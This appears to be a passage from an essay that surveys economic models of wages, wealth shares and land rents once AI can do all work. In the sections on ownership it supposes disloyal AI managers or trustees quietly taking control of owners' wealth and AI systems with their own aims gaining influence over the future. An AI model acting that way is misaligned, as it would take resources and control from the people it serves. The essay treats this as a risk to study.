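In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo builds a model in which machines can be far better at some tasks than at others, as Tabarrok expects. He assumes that people and computers can both do every kind of work, but that computers need more computing power, or compute, for some kinds than for others. An hour of accounting might take little compute to reproduce, and an hour of therapy might take a great deal. For physical work, he also includes the energy that machines need. He then lets compute grow without limit.

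Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand or become ever more valuable for the economy to keep growing. Producing energy and moving goods are likely examples. Accessory work, perhaps including crafts and fine dining, can stay at the same level while the rest of the economy grows.

Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, even where people have the comparative advantage. For example, if only people produced energy, its supply would stay roughly fixed while compute multiplied the output of everything else. Energy would become so valuable that it would be worth using compute to produce it, even inefficiently. Some accessory work may never become valuable enough to justify using compute, because the compute always has a better use.

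Once machines can do every job, a worker's pay depends on the compute her work saves. Suppose an hour of nursing would take 10 units of compute to reproduce, and each unit could produce $3 of output elsewhere. A hospital would not pay a nurse more than $30 an hour, and competition for nurses would keep it from paying much less. In accessory work that people still do, pay is lower than the cost of replacing them, because otherwise someone would automate the work.

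In the long run, output in Restrepo's model is

*Y* = *A* (*Q* + *H*)

*Q* is the economy's compute, and *A* is the output each unit produces. *H* is the value of all human work measured in compute, after the discount for accessory work. Suppose 100 workers each do work worth 10 units of compute, so *H* is 1,000. If *Q* is also 1,000, people earn half of all income. If *Q* grows to 100,000, they earn about 1 percent, but each worker's wage is still 10 × *A*. The labour share tends to zero because the rest of the economy grows faster than human work.

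Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second, and that all the world's computers might eventually do 10^54. At that level, eight billion people would earn less than one part in 10^26 of all income.

He expects wages to stop growing. But when he extends the model so that AI also does scientific research, better technology raises the output of every unit of compute. That should also raise the value of human work, so wages could keep rising even as labour's share of income disappeared.

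He also shows that total wages would end up higher than in an economy without AI. If 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce 1 percent of what everyone produced before AI, and so earn their old wages. If people outside the zone earned less than that, moving them into it would raise total output, and a competitive market would already have moved them.

But the workers need land for their zone, and they may not be able to afford it if machines can earn more from the same land. Restrepo says his proof fails when AI and people need the same limited resource, as they do in Barnett's formula. Both models lead to a tiny labour share, but only Barnett's includes the fixed resource that pulls wages down.

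Some workers could also lose a lot even if total wages rise. Restrepo finds that if there is too little compute to automate everything at once, automation proceeds gradually and total wages do not fall along the way. If compute is plentiful and employers are waiting for AI to learn each skill, pay can drop suddenly when it does. Workers whose skills AI learns last may earn far more until then than they eventually will. Smith describes a similar result in a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, where wages collapse, though not to zero, when machines take over the final task.

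### Will computing power stay scarce?

If pay depends on what compute is worth, people benefit when compute is expensive. Smith's case for well-paid human work depends on compute staying expensive. He imagines AI that is better than people at everything but limited by the number of chips. In an hour, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 of value in the same hour. Using the compute for medicine would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so the AI does the engineering and a human doctor sees the patient.

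The human doctor's fee depends on how valuable the other uses of the compute are. Suppose chips become so plentiful that the compute for an AI appointment rents for $900. That appointment is worth $1,000 to the patient, so it leaves him $100 better off. A human appointment is worth only $200 to him, so the human doctor has to charge $100 or less to compete. If the compute's rent falls to $800, the AI appointment leaves him $200 better off, and she can match that only by working for nothing.

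Smith answers that cheap AI makes society richer, and that a richer society finds more uses for AI, some of which will always be too valuable to give up for a medical appointment. He is right that compute never becomes free as long as people have to choose between uses. But in his own example, a price of $800 is already low enough to wipe out the doctor's wage.

Smith also says that high wages are possible but not guaranteed. Chips limit only AI, but people and machines both need energy and land. If AI becomes valuable enough, its owners could bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or even food. Smith argues that this may not happen, because chips are hard to make for reasons unrelated to energy. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, by a rule of thumb known as Rock's law. When he republished the 2024 post in 2026, he said its argument could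 support laws that stop data centres from using too much energy and land. Newman objects that this makes the argument political, because governments would be protecting people after comparative advantage had failed to do so.

In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes traces this disagreement about price to three principles that economists usually accept:

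- **More workers find more useful things to do.** A growing population has not made labour worthless. If AI is a kind of labour, there should always be more valuable work for it, and its price should stay high.
- **Manufactured goods become cheaper as factories make more of them.** If AI is a product made from chips, electricity and robots, its price should fall.
- **The world economy does not grow by far more than 100 percent a year.**

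Byrnes argues that the three cannot all be true of AGI. A high price makes it very profitable to build more AGI, which expands supply, and a low price makes it very profitable to find new uses for it, which expands demand. Each expansion drives the other, resulting in explosive growth. An economist who rejects such growth has to explain what stops supply or demand from expanding.

The price at any moment depends on which expands faster, and Byrnes does not try to settle that in the post. He guesses that the computing and electricity for an AI system that could do a skilled person's work would cost well under $0.10 an hour. A person who had to match that price would earn less than $0.80 in an eight-hour day. Because nobody has built such a system, he bases the guess on how much calculation a brain does, and he leaves out the cost of a robot body.

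The conflict is less stark if "high" and "low" wages are measured against different things. A commenter on the post noted that a chip's price could fall as a fraction of the whole economy while its price in rice or houses moved differently. Wages could likewise fall in terms of land and rise in terms of machine-made goods. Byrnes expects supply and demand to keep rising together until solar cells and factories cover the Earth's surface. Land would certainly be scarce by then, as in Barnett's formula.

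### Work that buyers want from people

These models leave out buyers who care who does the work. Restrepo suggests that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks whether a patient would refuse a brilliant AI therapist that was always available. But better performance may not win over buyers of human-intrinsic goods, which people value because a person provides them. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, but people still pay to watch other people play.

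In his Forethought essay, Trammell shows how a mild preference of this kind could keep the labour share high. He supposes that a person's satisfaction is

10 (1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

Here *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods, *L* is the quantity of human work, and e is about 2.718. She can get at most 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 from human work, however much she consumes, so she can live well without any human work.

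But the number of machines grows while the number of people hardly changes. Suppose *L* stays at 1 and prices reflect how much satisfaction one more unit of each good brings. People then spend 9 percent of their money on human work when *K* is 1, 52 percent when *K* is 5, and almost 99 percent when *K* is 10. By then they have so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing to them, but they still enjoy a live performance as much as before.

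Trammell doubts that this will happen. Rich people will also want scarce things other than human work, and may spend their money on beaches, historical artefacts or private flight paths. Some machine-made goods could remain valuable however many there are, because buyers use them to compete. A country that doubles its military robots may gain nothing if its enemy does the same, but either would fall behind if it stopped. Other buyers might always want more of what machines provide, such as extra years of life.

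Enjoying human work also takes time. People who spend an evening at a concert by human musicians give up whatever machines could offer them that evening, so if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, they might turn down even a free ticket. The same may be true of a meal by a human chef, since it takes the place of a dinner that a machine could make.

Trammell's strongest objection is that machines will supply new goods as well as more of the old ones. In 1940, original Coca-Cola made up more than half of American soda sales. Its share is now less than a fifth because companies invented other drinks, though it tastes the same and many people still love it. He also imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend all their extra money on singers, when in fact they went on to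 buy cars and phones.

Albrecht thinks this objection assumes too much, because demand for human work would disappear only if no purchase anywhere involved any human work. He supposes that 85 percent of spending goes to things AI produces, and that human work accounts for at least 30 percent of the cost of everything else, such as elder care and live performance. The labour share would then be at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percent.

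This calculation shows how a small human sector could keep the labour share above zero, but both percentages are assumptions. Wages can also fall below what people need to live on long before demand for their labour reaches zero. If workers earn about half of all income today, the economy would have to be about 11 times as large for a 4.5 percent share to equal today's total wages. Trammell also raises the possibility that a few famous entertainers could earn most of that 4.5 percent, which would leave very little for typical workers.

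There is some evidence that people value human work for its own sake. Albrecht describes experiments by the economist Alex Imas in which knowing that others could not have the same piece raised what buyers would pay for art by 44 percent when a person had made it and by 21 percent when AI had. According to research Albrecht also cites, rising incomes, not changing prices, account for more than three quarters of the historical shift in spending towards services.

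The experiments suggest that the preference is real, but they don't show how much of their income people would spend on it. The historical shift is harder to interpret because families who could afford a nurse or a teacher had to hire a person, and nobody knows how many would have chosen a machine that did the job better for less.

People also need money to hire one another. Byrnes points out in the comments on his post that jobs which appeal only to human customers bring no new money to people as a group. If a singer pays a barber and the barber buys a ticket to her concert, they pass the same money back and forth until one of them buys something from a machine-owned company. For such jobs to last, some people need another source of income, such as shares in the machine economy.

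## Whether people's share of wealth holds constant as machines multiply

Many people hope that once machines do the work, humanity as a whole will live off its shares in the machine economy. Whether that would last depends on what happens to those shares as the machines multiply.

### Three meanings of keeping what you own

"People will keep what they own" could mean that they keep the same fraction of all wealth, that they keep at least the same amount while their fraction falls, or only that they keep the same legal claims, such as title deeds and share certificates, whatever those come to be worth.

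The claim about fractions is close to the assumption Paul Christiano makes in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that whatever strategy an AI with its own aims uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a similar-sized group of people can use a matching one and gain about as much. By influence he means resources, such as money, that help with almost any goal. If people control 99 percent of resources, they can split into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI, and copy whatever it does. On average they should end up with 99 percent. Christiano assumes this for the sake of argument and treats making it true as a goal for research.

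Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, expects people's share of wealth to fall towards zero. But he thinks almost everyone could still become far richer than people are today.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel predict that nearly everything will eventually belong to whoever is richest when machines replace labour, or to their heirs. Their prediction depends on courts continuing to honour today's legal titles, a claim few people defend on its own.

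People could keep everything they own and still hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Suppose people own all the shares in a company, and each year it pays its AI managers in new shares equal to 2 percent of the total. Nobody loses a share, but after 35 years the AI managers own half the company. A homeowner's share of wealth could shrink too. The median American house costs about $411,000, the same as 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of the house's value comes from the building and from being near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect neither to gain much from automation.

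### When the fraction holds

Let *H* be the wealth people own and *M* the wealth machines own. Each grows at its rate of return minus the fraction that its owners spend each year. The ratio between them then changes at the difference between the two growth rates:

*H*/*M* after *t* years = (*H*/*M* at the start) × e^((*g* − *m*) × *t*)

Here *g* is the growth rate of human wealth and *m* is the growth rate of machine wealth. The formula treats returns and spending as continuous, and leaves out wages, gifts and theft. The human share stays constant only if *g* equals *m*.

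Suppose people start with 90 units of wealth and machines with 10, and both earn 20 percent a year. People spend 3 percent of their wealth a year and machines spend nothing, so people's wealth grows at a rate *g* of 17 percent and machines' wealth at a rate *m* of 20 percent. The two hold equal wealth after about 73 years. The human share is about 31 percent after 100 years and 2 percent after 200. It falls even though nobody takes anything from people and they are about 24 million times richer after a century.

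The human share would fall just as fast at any rate of return, as long as both sides earned the same rate. If both earned 5 percent, people would be only about seven times richer after a century.

Spending matters much more. Taking a fixed amount each year slows growth far less than taking a fixed fraction, as with the steel that went into bicycles. Suppose people spend a fixed 2.7 a year, which is 3 percent of the 90 they started with. At a 20 percent return, a fund of 13.5 pays 2.7 a year forever. If they set that fund aside and reinvest everything the other 76.5 earns, the 76.5 grows as fast as the machines' 10, and the human share settles at 76.5 ÷ 86.5, or about 88 percent.

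In each row of the table below, people start with 90 percent and machines earn 20 percent and spend nothing.

| What people earn | What people spend | Human share after 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% of wealth | 31% | 2% |
| 20% | 2.7 a year | 88% | 88% |
| 23% | 3% of wealth | 90% | 90% |
| 15% | Nothing | 6% | 0.04% |

People can avoid most of the dilution in the first row by spending less. In the last row, they already spend nothing, and their share still shrinks because they earn less.

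### How much wealth is enough

A smaller share does not by itself stop people from paying their bills. Suppose their needs cost *N* in the first year, the cost rises at a rate *c*, and their wealth earns *r*. To cover those needs forever, their wealth has to grow at least as fast as the cost does. A holding of *W* earns *rW*, and *N* of that goes on needs, so the holding grows by *rW* − *N*. Setting this equal to *cW* gives the smallest holding that is enough:

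*W* = *N* ÷ (*r* − *c*)

With needs of 2.7 in the first year and a return of 20 percent, the results are:

| Yearly rise in the cost of needs | Wealth required |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13.5 |
| 10% | 27 |
| 15% | 54 |
| 17% | 90 |
| 20% or more | No amount is enough |

Costs might rise this fast if machines bid up the price of land and energy. When costs rise 17 percent a year, people who start with 90 have exactly enough. Their needs take 3 percent of their wealth every year, and their share falls to 31 percent after a century, the same as when they could spend that 3 percent on luxuries. So we can't tell from the human share alone whether people are living well or could be ruined by one bad year.

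A 20 percent return that lasts forever is also a strong assumption. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Albrecht (2026) argues that capital grows without limit only if one more machine always earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. He puts that reward at 3 to 5 percent a year and thinks the most advanced AI hardware could lose 30 percent of its value each year, largely because newer models make it obsolete. At the lower reward, every new machine would have to earn 33 percent of its cost each year, however many machines already existed. If new machines earned less, accumulation would stop, perhaps with 70 or 80 percent of income going to capital and the rest to workers.

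This would hurt people by increasing the wealth they need to support themselves. If the return after depreciation fell to 3 percent, they would need wealth of 90, up from 13.5, to provide a constant 2.7 a year. But it would also help them, because they would still earn wages. If those wages covered their needs, they could reinvest all their profits and keep pace with machines that spent nothing.

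Albrecht's stopping point also depends on every saver wanting the same reward for waiting. A machine that needed no such reward would keep investing after people had stopped, which would push returns down further and increase the machine's share of wealth.

### Whether people could copy the machines

Christiano's assumption holds only if people can use their wealth in whatever way the machines use theirs, including saving nearly all of it. Christiano accepts that AI systems may care more about the long run than people do, but he expects this to give them only a one-time advantage. The example with fixed spending supports him, since people give up 13.5 of their 90 at the start and the rest grows as fast as the machines' wealth. If people's spending rises with their wealth, however, the machines' share grows every year.

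In the comments on the post, Wei Dai objected that even a one-time loss could be serious, because if people would care much more about the distant future after thinking it over, they could lose much of what they would have wanted. He also argued that an AI that goes along with its owner's mistakes, such as failing to understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it, will do worse than one that doesn't.

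Christiano replied that the owner can leave the strategy to her AI. She tells it to make money and to ensure that she stays in control of the company and its profits, rather than telling it to start a car company because she has heard they are profitable. This answers the worry about complicated strategies if her AI is both loyal and as capable as its rivals. Christiano also worries that some people may entrust their resources to a disloyal AI that seemed like a good idea at the time, and delegating strategy does not protect them.

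### Would people earn as much as machines?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he lists several that they leave unstated: people remain the main owners of capital; they stay in control of their decisions and invest sensibly, even though they are surrounded by much sharper minds; and everybody respects private property without limit, even when one person owns a galaxy. Mowshowitz finds this combination absurd. The first two premises bear directly on whether people could earn as much as machines.

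Ordinary savers already struggle to match the best returns. Young companies often do much of their growing while private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today. The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in its technology. Small investors cannot judge what secret technology is worth, and a company that publishes the details helps its competitors. AI could narrow the gap in returns by making such companies easier to value or by pooling small savings cheaply, but Trammell and Patel doubt it will close.

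This gap mainly divides rich people from everyone else. It lowers people's share of wealth only if machines own some of the private firms. Millidge thinks they will, and compares people to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The landowners had most of the capital and controlled politics, yet lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. Much of the growth went to new businesses. Some of these began with a small loan and expanded by reinvesting their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. Investors in an index fund, which buys a slice of every large listed company, would have the same problem, because the fund mostly holds companies that have already succeeded.

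Millidge also argues that people who finance AI businesses could not capture all the profit. A landlord who knew what a field yielded could charge a farmer almost the entire surplus as rent. But he had little idea what a factory on the same field would earn, so an industrialist could pay the going rent and keep most of the gain. In the same way, AI systems could keep and reinvest any profit that human investors did not know to charge for.

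Millidge points out that even a 1 percent leak eventually dilutes the original owners to almost nothing, but this could take a very long time. If people start out owning everything, spend nothing and earn 20 percent a year, and 1 percent of those earnings leaks to machines, people still own about 82 percent of all wealth after a century. If half the earnings leak, their share falls below 10 percent within 25 years. Millidge thinks that established owners today probably capture less than half of new value, so the faster case is closer to his view.

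The aristocrats' decline is weaker evidence that machines would dilute people's share of wealth than it seems, because the industrialists who overtook them were also people, and the human share stayed at 100 percent. In the discussion of Millidge's post on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter said that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that survived as nobles, not those that lost everything to conquest, revolution or land reform.

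Owners may also lose control of companies they still own. An investor with small stakes in hundreds of companies has little reason to watch any one of them closely, and managers know far more than she does about what goes on inside. Millidge expects AI managers to widen this gap, since they could think faster and coordinate better than the company's owners.

Another LessWrong commenter answered that this problem disappears if people can build loyal AI that is as competitive as the disloyal kind, because their AI systems could then find and monitor good investments for them. It would be as if the aristocrats had owned 90 percent of the capital in 1800 and 90 percent of the industrialists had devoted themselves to making them richer. The commenter concluded that people would probably keep most of the capital, provided nobody used violence. As in the production web, the outcome depends on loyalty,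 but here disloyal managers could take control of people's wealth without breaking any law.

### Which investors end up with the wealth

Investors with the same opportunities can end up with very different fortunes if they take different risks. Trammell and Patel base part of their argument on the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to risk in order to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose a venture has a 60 percent chance each year of doubling the money put into it and a 40 percent chance of losing it all. Someone who puts in half her wealth every year gains 10 percent a year on average. But after a typical decade, with six good years and four bad ones, she has lost 29 percent, since 1.5^6 × 0.5^4 ≈ 0.71. Over the same decade, someone who puts in a fifth of her wealth each year, the share given by the Kelly rule, gains 22 percent, and someone who puts in a twentieth gains 9 percent.

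If everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, those who invest in roughly this way will almost certainly own nearly everything, given enough time. Patience has a similar effect, because wealth grows faster when its owners spend less of it. Trammell and Patel conclude that wealth will end up with those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk, and can commit themselves and their heirs to doing the same. The argument doesn't establish how long this would take.

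Machines could be better suited than people to competing for wealth. They do not need to eat, and Trammell and Patel think it may be much easier to bind an AI to a policy than to bind a person to one. Mowshowitz argues that the highest returns will go to AI systems instructed to seek them, so if AI can own capital, it will eventually control all of it. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Jan Kulveit predicted that the human share would fall to roughly zero.

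But an owner could give her own AI the same instructions. Trammell and Patel expect everyone with the same budget for investment advice to get equally good advice. Her wealth would then grow more slowly than the machines' only because she spends some of it, and the example with a fixed 2.7 a year suggests that the effect could be very small.

People who expect such a contest may start saving for it early. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to replace all human labour at some unknown date. On that date, each household receives AI workers in proportion to its wealth raised to the power λ. A household three times as rich as another gets the same number of AI workers when λ is 0, three times as many when λ is 1 and nine times as many when λ is 2.

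Setting λ to 1 instead of 0 raises one-year interest rates from about 3 percent to between 10 and 16 percent, depending on how soon households expect AI to arrive. Households also begin by saving around 80 percent of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. Because they start equally rich and save equally, none gets ahead, and all would be better off if they could agree to save less.

Machines own nothing in this model, so it cannot show whether people's share of wealth would stay constant. It also leaves out inequality between households. If some households started richer, any λ above 0 would give them more of the income that people used to earn as wages.

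### Would machines own anything?

The law today does not recognise property rights for AI systems. If that continues, and every share can be traced back to a person, people will still own 100 percent of wealth on paper. Trammell and Patel describe such a world, in which even entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns, so the fortunes that founders make today would go to the owners of the AI. In Millidge's account, AI systems keep part of those fortunes. This difference explains much of the disagreement about the human share.

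Some people want to change the law. *Consider granting AIs freedom* describes an approach in which AI agents could own themselves and enter contracts, with the long-term aim of integrating them into the legal system. Mowshowitz thinks AI systems would find it very difficult to do business without property rights, but would end up with all the capital if they had them. The first claim seems too strong, because an AI agent could spend a company's money without owning any of it, as a purchasing manager does.

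Millidge sees little direct economic reason to build AI that works for itself instead of for people. He thinks it is more likely to arise through mistakes, because hostile people create it deliberately, or because companies gradually give their systems more autonomy. A LessWrong commenter countered that companies would build AI able to pursue long-term goals because it would be worth more to them, just as an employee with that ability is.

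Machines could also come to control wealth they do not own. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to family trusts and charitable foundations, especially those that commit to spending slowly. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, but this rule would hardly limit their growth if their annual returns were many times higher than that. If AI trustees ran a trust whose charter required them to keep it growing, its wealth might never reach anyone, even though it would legally count as human wealth.

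### What a constant total can hide

People as a group could keep 90 percent of all wealth forever while most of them owned almost nothing. American shareholdings are already very unequal. In 2023, according to figures Trammell and Patel cite, the richest 1 percent of households owned 54 percent of the publicly traded stock held by households, and the next 9 percent owned 39 percent. The next 40 percent owned 6 percent, and the poorer half owned 1 percent.

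Suppose people divided all human wealth in those proportions, with an average of 90 each, and everyone needed 2.7 a year. Even if prices never rose, each person would need 13.5 to live on the returns. Those in the poorer half would have 1.8 on average, less than a year's needs. The next 40 percent would average exactly 13.5, so any lasting rise in the cost of living would leave a typical member of that group short. The example overstates the danger somewhat, because Americans' total wealth is less concentrated than their stocks, and a family that owns its home has already covered part of its needs.

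Inequality could also grow after automation. Trammell and Patel measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits and 0.75 for wealth. They think income inequality might settle at about 0.95 even if everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no sudden losses, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Because the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns, Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising beyond 0.95.

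They are similarly pessimistic about poor countries, which have on average grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years. A poor country can grow quickly by importing modern equipment for workers who lack it. Once the equipment no longer needs workers, this advantage disappears, and income per person would depend mainly on how much capital each country had at the start. Families would face the same problem. Today someone who wastes an inheritance can get a job and save again, but without wages neither she nor her children could easily recover.

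Mowshowitz does not object to such inequality in itself. He would gladly let someone else own a galaxy if he could live in peace on $10 million a year. But he takes seriously the worry that great wealth turns into political power. He also agrees that people with no capital and no useful work to sell would need charity from governments or private donors to survive.

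## Whether people could still afford land, energy and food

People with an income can still lose their place if the prices of the things they need rise faster than their income. This could happen without anyone breaking a law. Machine-made goods would become cheaper, but land and other fixed resources would become more expensive, and food, housing and heat depend much more on those resources than on machine-made goods.

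### Which goods become dearer

Manufacturers can make more computing hardware, even when it is expensive. In 2024 an advanced Nvidia AI chip cost about $60,000, partly because few factories could make one, but Korinek is certain that the same computing power will cost much less within a few years. The supply of energy and raw materials is harder to increase than that of computers, but easier than that of land. Both are limited today, though Korinek expects people to get better at extracting them and at converting one into the other, perhaps through nuclear fusion.

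Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people could be short of necessities while drugs that induce pleasant moods and virtual worlds full of AI characters are plentiful. Bread takes farmland, fertiliser and fuel to produce, and housing takes land, while films and software need almost no land.

Being outbid for resources is one route to what they call "absolute disempowerment". Another affects even people who still have money to spend. As human customers account for a shrinking share of spending, companies may stop maintaining the supply chains that serve people. A fertiliser plant needs a minimum volume of sales to stay open, so it could close while some farmers were still willing to pay.

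### What a hundred times as many workers does to rent

Epoch AI's formula for output, *Y* = *A L^a K^b W^c*, can be used to calculate rents as well as wages. With the illustrative exponents 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a 100-fold increase in workers and capital raises output about 40-fold and cuts the daily wage from $200 to $80. In a competitive market, an acre earns its marginal product, *c* × *Y* ÷ *W*. Because the amount of land, *W*, stays the same, rent rises in proportion to output. A plot that rented for $10 a day would then rent for about $400.

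Dividing the wage by the rent shows how much land a day's work can pay for:

wage ÷ rent = (*a* ÷ *c*) × (*W* ÷ *L*)

General technology and capital don't change how much land an hour's wage buys, because they raise wages and rents by the same factor. The amount depends only on the number of workers per acre, so with 100 times as many workers on the same land, an hour's wage buys a hundredth as much.

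| What changes | Daily wage | Daily rent on the plot | Plots a day's wage can rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200 | $10 | 20 |
| Workers 100×, capital unchanged | $20 | $100 | 0.2 |
| Workers and capital 100× | $80 | $400 | 0.2 |
| Workers and capital 100×, technology 2.5× | $200 | $1,000 | 0.2 |
| Workers and capital 100×, technology 5× | $400 | $2,000 | 0.2 |

A wage of $80 a day may not be enough to live on, even for someone whose needs used to cost $25. Say $3 of that $25 paid for land, meaning the field that grows her food and the ground under her room. That part rises to about $120, so she couldn't get by even if everything else were free. Better technology could bring her wage back to $200, but it would also raise the cost of her land to $300. She can get by only if the land she needs used to cost less than $2 a day, a hundredth of her old wage.

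The result assumes that machines replace workers one for one, that competition sets wages and rents, and that machines can use the same land as people. It also assumes that land's share of income stays at 20 percent, however scarce land becomes. If producers can easily replace land with other inputs, that share will shrink and rent will rise less than 40-fold, but the share will grow if land is harder to replace than the formula implies.

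### Models in which land does not become dearer

Economists who write about AI often leave land out. Korinek's formula for an economy with human-level AI contains only capital, workers and machines, and he infers from it that no fixed input would hold back growth. He brings in land only when he discusses prices. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) also leave land out of their model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They expect the lasting bottleneck to be computers and robots, whose owners would eventually receive almost all income. The bottleneck could instead change over time, from robots while factories are still being built to land once factories have filled the good sites.

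Song (2026) makes a more direct challenge in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, arguing that cheap machine goods raise rents only if people end up spending less on them. Suppose people have 100 units of a general resource, which they can either enjoy directly or turn into machine goods. After buying machine goods, they spend equal amounts on renting land and on enjoying the resource directly. If they turn 60 units into machine goods, they enjoy the other 40 directly, and land rents also total 40.

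Now the cost of machine goods halves. If people buy one and a half times as many, they use 45 units on them, and rents rise to 55. But if they buy three times as many, they use 90 units, and rents fall to 10.

Song's argument shows that cheaper robots do not automatically make land more expensive. It is a weaker guide to a growth-maximising economy, because everyone in the model wants land for their own enjoyment. A company that wants another factory needs a site for it, and cheaper robots make that site more valuable to the company. The paper is also at an early stage. Song used AI tools extensively for the derivations and drafting, and notes that a person still has to do a final check of the proofs.

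### Could people ignore the machines?

One reply to the whole argument is that people can refuse to trade with machines on bad terms and trade with one another as before. They would have the same skills and needs, so they should be no poorer.

Restrepo's zone without AI is a version of the reply that people could withdraw from the AI economy. This reply fails if the people in the zone cannot afford its land. For example, people who already own a small farm could withdraw, but those who cannot afford one could not.

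Suppose a plot yields 4 units of food a year and a family needs 3, so a tenant family can pay at most 1 unit in rent. The owner of a machine company offers 2 units a year to rent the plot as a site for computers. A tenant family that matched the offer would have 2 units left and go hungry. A family that owns its plot can refuse the offer and keep growing its food.

The computers displace the tenants even though the family grows 4 units of food on the plot and the company pays only 2 to rent it. The family has to eat 3 of its units, which leaves 1 for rent. Trading only with other people would not help, because the family would still need a plot, and a landlord elsewhere can also get 2 units for one.

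Restrepo also argues that because people own land as well as their own labour, their wages and land rents together would rise even if land is fixed. The formula with exponents 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives the same result. If people own all the land in equal shares, each worker starts with $200 a day in wages and $80 in rent. After the 100-fold increase in workers and capital, she earns $80 in wages and about $3,180 in rent.

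So people as a group become much richer, and higher rents don't harm someone who owns an average amount of land, but someone with no land has only the $80. Restrepo's conclusion that AI cannot make people "collectively worse off" is about the total, which could rise even while most tenants lost their homes.

Assets other than land could also protect them. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to leave most people vastly better off even as wages collapse, because people also earn income from investments. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the answer. Investments would protect a tenant if she had enough of them and their returns kept up with her rent.

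### How owners could lose their land

The family that owns its plot is safe only as long as it can keep the plot. Suppose the government takes half of the plot's rental value in tax. If companies offer 2 units to rent the plot, the tax is 1, and the family has exactly the 3 units it needs. If they offer 4, the tax is 2, and the family is left with 2 units whether it farms the plot or leases it out. It then has to find money elsewhere or sell.

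If the offers reach 6, the family can lease out the plot, pay 3 in tax and buy the food it needs with the rest. The family is therefore most at risk when rents are high enough to make the tax unaffordable but too low to live on. At a tax rate of 25 percent, it would never fall short. Typical property taxes are closer to this rate. A yearly tax of 1 percent of a plot's price is 20 percent of the rent if plots sell for 20 times their annual rent.

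Selling the land is risky because the proceeds may eventually run out. If land sells for 20 times its yearly rent, a plot that could be rented out for 2 units a year sells for 40, enough to buy more than 13 years of food. Invested at 5 percent, that money earns 2 units a year, but the family needs 3. If it covers the difference from its savings, they run out in about 22 years. The family would need 60 units to live on the returns forever, even if food prices never rose.

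Some families would sell anyway, to pay a debt or a hospital bill, and others would divide their land among their children. If two children each inherit half the plot, each gets 2 units a year, which is too little for a family. A machine company has fewer reasons to sell because it has no retirement or illness to pay for, so over several generations ownership of land would tend to pass from people to machines.

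For people who own no land, dilution is a more serious problem with land than with machine-made goods. In Song's model, each person's share of land use is a weighted average of her share of purchasing power and her share of land ownership. If someone owns no land and her share of purchasing power falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, she can use a thousandth as much land as before. She could be unable to rent a field even if she owned far more robots than she used to.

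### What could keep necessities affordable

Farmers could grow food on less land. If the plot yielded 8 units instead of 4, the tenant family could pay up to 5 in rent and outbid a company that offered 2. But companies could raise their offers as the machine economy grew. If machines increased the workforce by 30 percent a year and the amount of land stayed the same, an hour's wage would buy about 23 percent less land each year. For a worker living on her wage, the land needed for her food and housing would have to shrink just as fast, to about a fourteenth of the original area after ten years. Stacked indoor farms or food grown in tanks of microbes might achieve that reduction once, but could not keep repeating it every decade.

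These methods replace land with energy, so they help most if energy becomes cheap. The human body needs very little energy. An adult's food supplies about 115 watts on average, so eight billion people need a little under one terawatt, while roughly 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth.

Meeting human needs could one day take few physical resources, but it now takes a lot of land because farming captures sunlight very inefficiently. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization counts about 4.8 billion hectares of agricultural land, more than a third of the Earth's land surface, and roughly two thirds of it is pasture.

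Even if energy were cheap, people who depend on wages might not be able to afford enough food. Epoch AI expects machines to do more work than people per unit of energy, even on hardware no more efficient than a brain, because machines do not get tired or distracted. Suppose a machine can do a day's work on half the energy in a worker's daily food, and competition drives the daily wage down to the cost of that energy. Even if food costs no more than the energy it contains, the wage buys only half the food the worker needs, whatever the price of energy.

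Companies could also put their machines on land that few people want. Korinek suggests that high land prices may eventually push machines beyond the Earth, and well before that companies could use deserts or platforms at sea. This would put a ceiling on rents. If a company can run the same computers in a desert for an extra 0.8 units of food a year, it will never pay more than 0.8 for the family's plot, and the family can afford to outbid it. If the extra cost is 2 units, the ceiling is too high to help the family.

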